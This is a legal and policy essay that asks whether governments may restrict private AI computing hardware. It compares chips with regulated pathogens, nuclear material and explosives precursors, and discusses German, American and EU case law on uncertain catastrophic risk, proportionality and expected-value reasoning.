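The benefits are even harder to measure, and the attack that led to the possession rules raises a question about them. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had prepared and posted the letters alone. Ivins killed himself that July as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no jury heard the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, relying on a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask in his charge, and on circumstantial evidence such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory just before the mailings.

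A National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had said. The FBI had not fully explored whether the same genetic variants might have arisen independently in another batch. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not examine the rest of the investigation and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

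If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, requiring a possession licence would not have stopped him, because he worked for a government laboratory that had good reason to hold anthrax. He kept working there for years after the individual checks began. A court-authorised panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. But the statutory bar covers people whom an authority has committed to an institution or found incompetent, and many people with serious difficulties fall into neither category. The Tier 1 assessments are meant to identify people the bar doesn't cover, but they depend on colleagues noticing and reporting problems, and nobody has shown how often that works.

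If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the licence looks more useful. The spores belonged to a strain that scientists kept in laboratories, so another culprit would probably have needed access to a laboratory or help from someone who had it. Registration would have given investigators a complete list of places to look, and the transfer rules would have created records of shipments between laboratories.

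The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence than it appears. Laboratories also reported none between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. But a full set of vials does not prove that nobody has taken a living organism, whereas an inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing it. Many listed agents also occur in nature, so someone with the right training may not need a laboratory's stock. The rules are most useful for agents such as smallpox that exist almost nowhere outside laboratories. For the others, they obstruct people like Harris, who had to lie to a supplier to get what he wanted.

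### How penalties fall on researchers

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said investigators had pressed him into making it. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples into the country and defrauding his university over payments from drug companies.

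The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the charges involving plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, nearly all financial. Three concerned a package of plague samples he sent to Tanzania without an export licence and under a misleading description. He was sentenced to two years in prison and lost his career, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

Prosecutors relied on older laws on exports, transport and fraud, so Butler's case did not test the registration rules, which took effect only in February 2003. The case still shows that established scientists bear most of the risk of prosecution under a strict regime. They keep records, answer inspectors' questions and can be prosecuted for mistakes in either, whereas a terrorist who steals plague bacteria will not report it. Butler's supporters thought the government had punished him for raising the alarm.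 Prosecutors could reply that he had shipped plague with a false label, and that a good reputation is no defence.

Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent bioscientists after the first prosecutions. Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, had been charged under the PATRIOT Act for keeping old anthrax samples he found while clearing out a freezer. He avoided a trial by agreeing to community service. Many investigators in the survey Morse cites worried that an accidental violation could ruin their careers, which might discourage the honest reporting that the system depends on. Enforcement looks gentler now, as officials referred one of 230 entities to investigators for possible penalties in 2024.

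A court weighing the overall balance should count this chilling effect against the restriction, even though it cannot be quantified. A legislature can reduce the effect by reserving prison for people who act knowingly, as the main American possession offences do, and by treating people who promptly report a loss more leniently than those who conceal it.

### Britain's duty to notify

Britain responded to the same attacks with the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Act begins by requiring the occupier of any premises to notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using a listed pathogen or toxin there. The occupier does not need the Home Secretary's permission to start, and after notification the work can go ahead under ordinary health and safety law, which has its own controls on dangerous organisms.

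Police may then ask what security the site has, require improvements and demand the names of everyone with access. Ministers can order the occupier to dispose of a substance if security is inadequate, or to keep out a particular person on grounds of national security or public safety. An excluded person can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission. Breaking the rules is punishable by up to five years in prison.

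The British approach puts the burden of acting on the government. An American scientist with an old conviction is barred automatically, while a British one can work unless a minister decides that she is a danger. The British approach fits the necessity step better because the restriction follows from an assessment of the individual. The two systems differ less in practice, since British police can check everyone on the list of names they have, and American officials approve nearly everyone.

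An American scientist who called registration excessive could point out that Britain, a comparable country, has used a milder system for over twenty years. The government could answer that thefts and attacks are too rare in either country for anyone to tell which system works better. According to Morse, Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on safety rules dating back to 1900, which already required people working with dangerous pathogens to be qualified and licensed.

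### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

All these regimes assume that a dangerous organism comes from somebody who already has it. But companies now make DNA to order, and the National Academies' *The Select Agent Regulations* reported that a federal advisory board warned in 2006 that this technology was rapidly lowering the barriers to obtaining pathogens. The board also warned that natural variation and genetic engineering make it unclear exactly which organisms a list of names covers. American rules already treat genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus as a select agent. But a customer could order dangerous material that falls outside that definition, and the company that takes the order may be the only one in a position to notice.

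Screening rules therefore regulate the service of making genetic material to order. The company checks each order against a list of sequences of concern, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports suspicious orders. Most customers lose only a little privacy. Screening is also an obvious milder alternative to limits on computing for a government worried that AI could help people make biological weapons.

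In the United States, however, screening has mostly been voluntary or a condition of funding. A 2024 White House framework required scientists with federal research money to buy only from companies that screened, starting in April 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening. A funding condition is easy to defend in court because scientists can decline the money, but it does not cover private buyers without federal funding.

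Legislators have proposed closing that gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in early 2026, would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would create similar duties in the EU. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) argued that US biosecurity tools had not kept pace with technology and that the system was "structurally incapable" of detecting some kinds of threat.

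A mandatory rule would have a good chance in court because it would apply to companies that already handle the orders, many of which screen them voluntarily. The rule would work less well if customers no longer needed those companies. Laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, which is why the 2024 framework also covered the machines' manufacturers. If such machines became cheap and powerful enough to replace commercial suppliers, a government might have to go back to deciding who may own one.

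## Can a small chance of a very large harm justify a restriction?

### The search for sleepers

The anthrax letters of 2001 led the United States to control who may keep dangerous germs. In Germany, the attacks of 11 September that year led the police to search the records of millions of people who had done nothing suspicious. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, and officials feared that other "sleepers" still lived there as ordinary students. The police collected data from universities, residents' registers and the national register of foreigners, then filtered it for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and were born in, or citizens of, certain mainly Muslim countries.

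In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police received about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched. About 32,000 records from across the country went to a national database, where officials compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilots' licences. When the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled on the searches more than four years later, they had not found any sleepers.

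A Moroccan student in Duisburg brought the case. The state's police act allowed such searches only to avert a "present danger", which traditionally meant harm that had begun or was almost certain to begin very soon. After the attacks, German courts disagreed about how to apply this test. According to *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* (2006), a higher court in Frankfurt kept the traditional meaning, while courts in Düsseldorf, Koblenz and elsewhere accepted a lower probability of harm. The courts that rejected the student's complaint were among those that accepted a lower probability, because the possible damage was so great.

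The Constitutional Court ruled for the student by six votes to two. It accepted that the searches had a legitimate aim, that they could help even if they rarely produced anything useful, and that no milder measure would have worked equally well. It rejected them only when it weighed the overall balance. A general threat of terrorism, even a persistent one, did not justify them. The police needed a specific danger, meaning that the facts of the individual case made harm likely in the foreseeable future. A danger lasting years, including one from sleepers, could qualify, but only if the police had facts to support it, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack.

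The court set no fixed threshold for how likely the harm must be. The required probability falls as the possible harm becomes graver, rises as the interference with people's rights becomes heavier, and also depends on the measure's prospects of success. But the court held that the state needs a sufficient probability of harm even when protecting exceptionally important interests, and it ruled out "purely speculative investigations". It considered these searches a heavy interference because they used data on religion, combined information from many sources, risked stigmatising Muslims and affected huge numbers of people who had given the police no reason to investigate them.

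Justice Haas, dissenting, thought the interference was minor because people had already given this information to public bodies, and the computer discarded nearly all of it before any official looked at a name. She also said the number of people did not matter, because each experienced only the search of their own data. She relied on the principle of reverse proportionality, under which the police may act on a lower probability when the possible damage is greater. She argued that the searches would be useless if the police had to wait until a danger was already present.

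The majority also accepted that the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a restriction. It disagreed with Haas about how much the searches interfered with people's rights, and it required a minimum probability. Haas did point to factual signs of a terrorist threat, but her principle contains no minimum. Taken literally, her principle would let a government act on almost no evidence if the feared disaster was terrible enough.

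A German owner of seventeen chips would cite the majority, because a possession ban also affects people who aren't suspected of anything. The ruling would be of limited help, though, because the court required a specific danger on the grounds that the searches interfered so heavily with privacy. It said that legislators may sometimes authorise lighter measures before such a danger exists. An order to move a cluster into a monitored building interferes mainly with property, but a device that reported its owner's work would resemble the searches.

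### Residual risk at Kalkar

The Federal Constitutional Court had earlier let the government accept a small chance of a far larger disaster, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The case concerned a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes plutonium as it runs. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site asked the courts to revoke its construction permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and the question went to the Constitutional Court.

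The judges upheld the Act. They read it as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the consequences, but not zero. They called the remaining risk the residual risk. They reasoned that citizens have to live with some uncertainty because human knowledge is limited, and a state that insisted on certainty could hardly license any technology.

The court said that "only the future will show" whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful. Until then, the legislature and the government were politically responsible for the decision, and judges should not substitute their own assessment because they had no legal criteria for making it. The court also imposed a duty to keep watch, under which the legislature might have to reconsider its decision if unexpected developments cast doubt on it, and would have to act if the feared dangers became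 probable.

The farm owner in Kalkar wanted the state to stop somebody else's activity, while the student in the profiling case wanted the state to leave him alone, and this difference helps reconcile the two decisions. The court gives legislators wide freedom to tolerate a remote danger, but much less freedom to impose heavy burdens on uninvolved people because of one. Neither case decided whether parliament may close down a lawful industry over a residual risk that it once accepted.

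A later case came close to that question. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German parliament brought forward the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016) largely upheld the law. The court held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous, but that it owed the operators better compensation for some of their losses. Kersten (2012) had asked whether the law was really a farewell to residual risk, since it allowed the last reactor to run until the end of 2022.

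That ruling is probably the best German precedent for a government that wants to restrict a technology to prevent an unlikely disaster. The court let parliament change its mind about how much risk was acceptable. But a reactor had already melted down, and the law affected a few large companies in an industry that had always depended on state permission.

### Discounting the evil by its improbability

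American judges have dealt with this problem mainly in cases about speech. From 1919 they used Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's test, which let the government punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of a harm Congress had power to prevent. The test caused difficulty in 1949, when a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*, prosecutors had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution.

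The appeal judge, Learned Hand, upheld the convictions by rewording the test. He wrote that a court should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six to two in *Dennis v United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's wording in an opinion for four justices.

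Hand had already expressed this idea as algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He said that a barge owner is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause. In Dennis, the burden was the lost speech and the loss was a revolution. But nobody could estimate the chance of a communist revolution in America from past experience, as harbour owners can for loose barges.

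Vinson did not estimate the probability. He wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed", and that even a hopeless uprising would do enough damage to justify Congress in preventing it. He therefore rejected the probability of success as the criterion, which largely removed the discount for improbability he had just adopted. For evidence of danger he relied on the party's strict discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with communist states.

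The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had said at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The justices unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

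The short unsigned opinion in *Brandenburg* barely explained why the law had changed. It cited *Dennis* as if that case had already followed the new rule, which is hard to reconcile with Vinson's opinion there. Justice Douglas was more candid in a separate opinion, writing that the threats in the earlier cases had been "often loud but always puny" and that judges attached to the existing order had made them seem serious. An encyclopedia entry, *Brandenburg v. Ohio 395 U.S. 444 (1969)*, explains the wider objection that the older tests depended on judges' guesses about the consequences of speech, and a judge who disliked what someone said could always foresee the worst.

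The size of the imagined harm made this problem worse. A judge can heavily discount the violent end of constitutional government as unlikely and still find the risk serious enough to justify a prison sentence. Requiring imminence gives a court facts it can check, such as who was listening and what the speaker wanted them to do that day. It also gives opponents time to answer the speaker, which is normally the better remedy.

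Brandenburg protects people who advocate lawbreaking, so it would not directly protect someone who owns chips. The Supreme Court did not require imminence in Humanitarian Law Project, where it treated training for terrorist groups as a form of support. Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive* resembled Hand's formula more than Brandenburg. But the history of Dennis should make judges wary of any test in which the size of a feared disaster can make up for a lack of evidence that it is likely.

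### Antibiotics and the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle in European Union law, governments may restrict a product before scientists have established that it is harmful. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in September 2002, is the leading case on how much evidence they need. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the ruling and its background.

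In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to people, so that related drugs would stop working for them. Danish experts had raised this concern, although Danish doctors were not yet using those drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition replied that there was no immediate risk in Denmark, and that nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance was spreading from animals. The committee thought a later Danish study on live rats added nothing new, but the EU went ahead with the ban.

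The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, they had to obtain the most thorough scientific assessment they could of the harm's likelihood and severity. The scientific advice had to meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If the authorities rejected an expert committee's opinion, they had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

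The authorities could then decide how much risk society should accept, because scientists have no democratic mandate to make that choice. The court would intervene only if the authorities made a manifest error, and it found none. Several studies supported a link between feed and resistance in people, doctors had observed resistance worldwide, and resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread. The court added that waiting for patients to suffer would defeat the purpose of precaution.

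Pfizer differs from the German profiling case in what the evidence had to show. The EU did not need facts about any particular farm, because it was regulating a product that might be dangerous wherever farmers used it. A limit on chips would work the same way. To meet the Pfizer standard, legislators would need experiments or other research supporting each main step from the use of computing power to the harm. They would not need an agreed probability of disaster, but a persuasive story alone would not be enough.

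Deciding when a risk is purely hypothetical can still be difficult. Pfizer's case was fairly easy here, since biologists understood how resistance spreads and mainly lacked figures on how much of it came from antibiotics in animal feed. A court would find the question harder if experts disagreed about whether the mechanism existed.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because restrictions carry risks too. Banning an antibiotic may leave more animals sick, and slowing research may delay a cure. A principle that forbade every risky step would therefore forbid both the activity and the ban. The objection does not defeat the rule in Pfizer, which permits but does not oblige governments to act, and still requires any ban to be proportionate. It does mean a court should ask what a restriction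 would put at risk as well as what it would prevent.

### Churches and curfews

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people were already dying every day, but courts were uncertain how much each restriction would reduce infections. The American and German courts had broadly similar evidence about how the virus spread but reached opposite results.

In October 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York limited religious services to 10 people in the worst-affected areas (red zones) and 25 in orange zones. Businesses the state classed as essential could admit any number of people. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the limits by five to four. It applied strict scrutiny because the rules treated places of worship worse than some shops. The majority accepted that slowing the virus was a compelling interest but thought the rules were much tighter than necessary.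 New York's limits were stricter than those in other badly affected places, there was no evidence that these congregations had spread the disease, and the state could have set limits according to the size of the building. Nearly all the diocese's affected churches could seat at least 500.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had compared churches with the wrong businesses. People in a church sit together indoors for an hour or more, talking and singing, which medical experts considered especially risky. Theatres and concert halls posed a similar danger, and New York had closed them. The majority conceded that the justices were not public health experts, but said the Constitution cannot be "put away and forgotten" even in a pandemic. Six months earlier, also by five to four, the Court had left California's limit on worship in place. Justice Barrett had since replaced Justice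 Ginsburg, which probably affected the outcome more than anything scientists had learned in between.

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 restricted far more people. It applied automatically in any district where the weekly rate of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days. People had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., with exceptions such as work, medical emergencies and solitary exercise until midnight. A household could meet only one other person at a time. In May the Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew while it considered the case. The Local reported that the judges thought the curfew's effectiveness could be "debated" but was not "implausible".

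The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (November 2021). It had asked experts where people caught the virus, whether any other measure would work as well as reducing contacts, and whether 100 infections was a sensible trigger. Twelve medical and scientific bodies replied. Because the science was unsettled, the judges asked only whether parliament's assessment of what it knew was tenable, and concluded that it was. They also warned that governments may consider extensive curfews only in "situations involving extreme danger". *Situation of extreme danger*, a commentary on Mondaq, described the ruling as giving the legislature broad discretion but not "carte blanche".

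The outcomes differed partly because New York had singled out worship, while the German restrictions covered everyone in a district. Another reason is that gaps in the evidence count against the state under strict scrutiny, whereas the German court accepted parliament's assessment of uncertain evidence as long as it was reasonable. The German law was also easier to uphold because the curfew ended in a district once infections had stayed below the threshold for five working days, and the whole scheme expired on 30 June 2021.

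A limit on computing would resemble the German law if it applied to every owner according to a published number, and would be more like New York's rules if it exempted favoured industries. Legislators could easily copy the German law's expiry date, but its automatic trigger would be harder to copy because they have no daily measure of AI danger that could switch a limit on and off.

### A formula for weighing uncertain harms

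Judges who weigh a right against a danger rarely explain how much the uncertainty counts. The German legal philosopher Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, proposed a formula that makes them say so. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is:

weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right, and the bottom line describes the public interest. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the public interest would suffer without the measure. Each W is the general importance of that right or interest, whatever the facts of the case. Each R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on that side. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the restriction stands if it is below 1. Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that a tie, a result of exactly 1, normally favours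 the government because a restriction is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the benefit.

Alexy assigns a value of 1 to a light interference or harm, 2 to a moderate one and 4 to a serious one. He rates the reliability of the assumptions as 1 if they are certain or reliable, one half if they are plausible, and one quarter if they are merely not evidently false.

Suppose that a law is certain to interfere moderately with a right, and that the harm it is meant to prevent is serious. If both interests are equally important in general, the W terms cancel out. With fully reliable evidence of the harm, the right's weight relative to the harm is 2 ÷ 4 = ½, so the harm outweighs the right. With merely plausible evidence, the harm counts for half as much, and the result is 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie. With evidence that is only not evidently false, the result is 2 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 2, so the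 right outweighs the harm. The table shows the same calculation for lighter and heavier restrictions.

| Interference with the right | Reliable evidence of serious harm | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | ¼: restriction stands | ½: restriction stands | 1: tie |
| Moderate (2) | ½: restriction stands | 1: tie | 2: right prevails |
| Serious (4) | 1: tie | 2: right prevails | 4: right prevails |

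The formula can also expose assumptions that a court has not stated. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, although it found the evidence that the ban was necessary only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as one half. The highest score for a harm is 4, and halving it leaves 2, the score for a moderate interference. The ban could therefore survive only if the judges considered it a moderate interference at most. That rating could be disputed, because people can be imprisoned for possessing cannabis.

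The formula has two weaknesses when a harm is very large. First, its three-step scale stops at 4, so the death of everyone on Earth would count no more than any other serious harm. Second, the choice of scales can decide the case. Alexy also offers a nine-step scale, on which the values double from 1 to 256. On that scale, the worst possible harm would count for 256 × ¼ = 64 even on the weakest evidence, enough to tie with an interference in the lower part of the serious range and to outweigh any moderate one. On the three-step scale, such weak evidence could not justify a moderate interference. A judge using the nine-step scale could reduce the weight of the harm by also adding lower steps to the reliability scale, which Alexy permits.

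The other weakness is that reliability, the R in the formula, differs from probability. R measures how well founded an assumption is, and people can be completely sure that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. A judge who was sure that a disaster was very unlikely would therefore have to reduce the value of the harm rather than R, and the formula has no rule for how much to reduce it.

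Critics reject this kind of weighing altogether. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that it has no rational standards, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The lawyer Bernhard Schlink called the results subjective, and the American scholar Alexander Aleinikoff doubted that anyone can compare such different things. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution and give reasons that others can criticise.

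Alexy's example is a case in which a court had ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic army officer. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It overturned the damages for the phrase "born murderer", because the phrase was part of a running joke and did the officer moderate harm at most. It let him recover damages for the word "cripple", which it considered a serious humiliation. In Alexy's terms, the magazine's right weighed at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 in the dispute over "born murderer" and 4 ÷ 4 = 1 in the dispute over "cripple".

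The example supports Alexy's claim that balancing can be reasoned, but it does not show that two judges would choose the same values. The five-to-four split in Bank Mellat suggests they often would not. Another critic, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, feared that balancing lets constitutional judges rule in place of parliament. Borowski replies that judges must leave parliament enough discretion, including the freedom to decide ties. Duarte (2021), in *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula*, accepts the aim of a formula but argues that Alexy's equation does not match the verbal rules it is meant to express.

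### Multiplying the chance by the harm

Economists would assess an unlikely disaster by its expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths. Almost no right that a court protects would outweigh a loss on that scale. By this calculation, seizing every private AI chip in the world would be justified if it removed the danger.

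Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended this kind of reasoning in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. If a particle accelerator had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth, its expected cost would be $60 million a year, which its scientific benefits would have to justify. This method has an advantage over ordinary legal reasoning because it can weigh disasters that have never happened. People tend to ignore such disasters, and courts cannot wait for a record of past cases when the event would leave no survivors.

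Posner had earlier applied the same approach to speech. In a 1986 article, he extended Hand's formula and proposed that the government may restrict speech if V + E < P × L ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ. V is the value of the lost speech, E the cost of legal mistakes, P the probability of harm and L its size. Dividing by (1 + i)ⁿ discounts a harm that is n years away at an annual rate of i. Under this formula, a large enough harm can justify a restriction even if it is distant, which Brandenburg does not allow.

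The figure of 800,000 expected lives overstates the case for any single restriction, because no measure would remove the whole danger. If a possession ban reduced the risk by a tenth, it would save 80,000 expected lives. If a licensing rule achieved nine-tenths of that reduction, the ban would save only 8,000 more. This comparison follows the same logic as the necessity step, and a careful defender of expected value would accept it. But even 8,000 expected lives would outweigh most people's interest in keeping their chips at home, so the correction would seldom change the result.

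The probability matters far more. If the true chance of the disaster is 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss is 0.8 of a life, and the case for a ban disappears. Observation cannot show which figure is closer, because the event has never happened. Posner recognised this problem and suggested working backwards from the cost of a precaution. If society valued the freedom lost under a restriction as highly as 1,000 lives, the restriction would need to reduce the chance of 8 billion deaths by at least 1 in 8 million to be worthwhile. A judge could then ask whether the evidence supported a reduction of that size. That would be better than asking for the exact probability, but evidence is unlikely to distinguish a reduction of 1 in 8 million from one of 1 in 8 billion.

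A chip owner can also argue from a small chance of a very large harm. Suppose she claims a 1 in 10,000 chance that research on private clusters will prevent a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Her figure is as hard to refute as the government's, so the two cancel out. This is a numerical version of Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle. A court could decide between the two claims only by asking which side had better evidence, which the German and EU courts already require.

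Sunstein nevertheless supported special precautions against catastrophes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Where experts can estimate the probabilities, he would begin with expected value. Where they can't, he would sometimes choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, provided that it did not cost too much. Critics of that approach reply that someone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any policy. The approach therefore needs both his limit on cost and evidence that the outcome is plausible.

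He has also warned that when people picture a vivid disaster, they tend to neglect how unlikely it is, which he calls probability neglect. In *Laws of Fear* he argued that courts should be most suspicious when a frightened majority places the burden on an identifiable minority, because the majority then has little reason to consider how heavy that burden is. The German searches placed such a burden on Muslim students. A chip limit would formally apply to everyone, but it would mainly burden a small number of companies, researchers and enthusiasts.

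A more basic objection is that expected value treats rights as just one more loss to be weighed. The same 800,000 deaths that would justify taking a person's chips would also justify locking up AI researchers without trial. Posner would answer that no right is absolute and that the calculation should include the loss of liberty and the harm of setting a precedent. That answer works for moderate dangers, but when the expected harm is large enough, any finite value placed on liberty becomes too small to matter, and the calculation can justify almost any restriction. The German court prevented this by requiring a minimum probability and specific facts for serious interferences with rights, however grave the threat.

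If a minimum standard of evidence applies, a government that is right about a disaster but cannot yet prove it has to hold back, and its proof might come too late. Haas made this point about terrorists, and it is stronger for a danger that could occur only once. The best reply is that lighter restrictions require less evidence. A government that lacks the facts to justify a heavy restriction can still order tests or require companies to report incidents, which may supply the missing facts.

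## How far does computing hardware resemble these materials?

A government defending a limit on private computing would point to materials the law already controls. It would probably begin with uranium and plutonium, because writers on AI policy have made that comparison for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

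### Uranium or centrifuges?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI chips with uranium stage by stage. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or weapons material. Factories make chips, and developers use them to train models. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and inspectors could monitor each stage. Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

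Belfield (2025), one of that paper's lead authors, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Critics of the nuclear analogy mainly object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz attributes this view to Kaushik, to Klyman and Piliero, and to Sepasspour, who also thinks AI is developing too quickly and unpredictably for the comparison to hold. Hatz replies that an analogy between unlike things can still be useful, because it provides concepts, draws attention to approaches that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of using the analogy in policy research, but it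 would not help a government in court. A judge could rely on the nuclear rules as a precedent only if chips resembled plutonium in the respects that justified those rules.

Sastry and colleagues concede several differences, the most useful being that a chip is more like a centrifuge, which does the processing, than like uranium, which is processed. When American law first regulated such equipment, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it exempted the smallest research plants from government ownership. A similar exemption for computing would cover any cluster too small to train a dangerous model within a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s would easily qualify today, because they would need about 50 years to complete a training run at the EU's threshold.

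The same paper recommends exempting small-scale computing from regulation and concentrating on industrial quantities. A government could therefore cite it to support licensing large data centres, but it could also help the owner of seventeen chips challenge a possession ban.

### The features a court would compare

| Feature | AI chips | Fissile material | Explosives precursors | Select agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
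| Harmless uses | Nearly all uses | Power, research, medicine | Nearly all uses | Research, vaccines, diagnosis |
| Holders | A few companies have most chips, with many small owners | Few | Millions of customers | 230 registered US organisations in 2024 |
| Does the threshold track the harm? | Loosely, and less well each year | Closely | Fairly well, until attackers switch substances | Pathogens have no minimum, toxins have fixed limits |
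| Does use consume the item? | No | Slowly, in a reactor | Yes | No, and pathogens multiply |
| Detection and tracing | Easy for large data centres, hard for small clusters | Easier, through radiation and weighing | Hard after the sale | Hard, since a tiny sample can regrow |
| Milder substitute for the user | Cloud computing | Sometimes, less enriched fuel | Weaker solutions, other products | Sometimes, weakened strains |
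| Expressive use | Often | No | No | Rarely |

Chips are closest to precursors in their share of harmless uses. Someone who buys sixteen chips may want to study proteins, forecast the weather or run a chatbot, just as most buyers of hydrogen peroxide want to clean something. But when the European Commission restricted precursors, it could cite deadly bombings that had used them. A government restricting chips would have to rely more on predictions.

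The number of holders is harder to classify. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, as Barnett notes, and their owners resemble the small group of nuclear licensees. But the total supply is very large. *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If 1% of that power went to small buyers, it would be enough for 1,250 clusters at the draft treaty's limit.

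Chips are also harder to trace than nuclear material because they emit no radiation that border scanners could detect. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would be nearly 100,000 chips.

Power use reveals a large training run, but not reliably a small one. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Sixteen H100s at their full 700 watts each would use about 270 a day, not counting cooling. Cloud companies can detect training more reliably because they can monitor activity on their machines, and software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work, and it can't monitor a cluster that someone runs at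 home.

Because chips are durable, a cluster can do one training run after another, and a single purchase may matter for years, whereas a bottle of acid is soon empty. Durability also makes a new limit harder on existing owners. Owners of precursors could comply by using up their stock before a deadline, but chip owners would be left with an expensive machine to move or sell.

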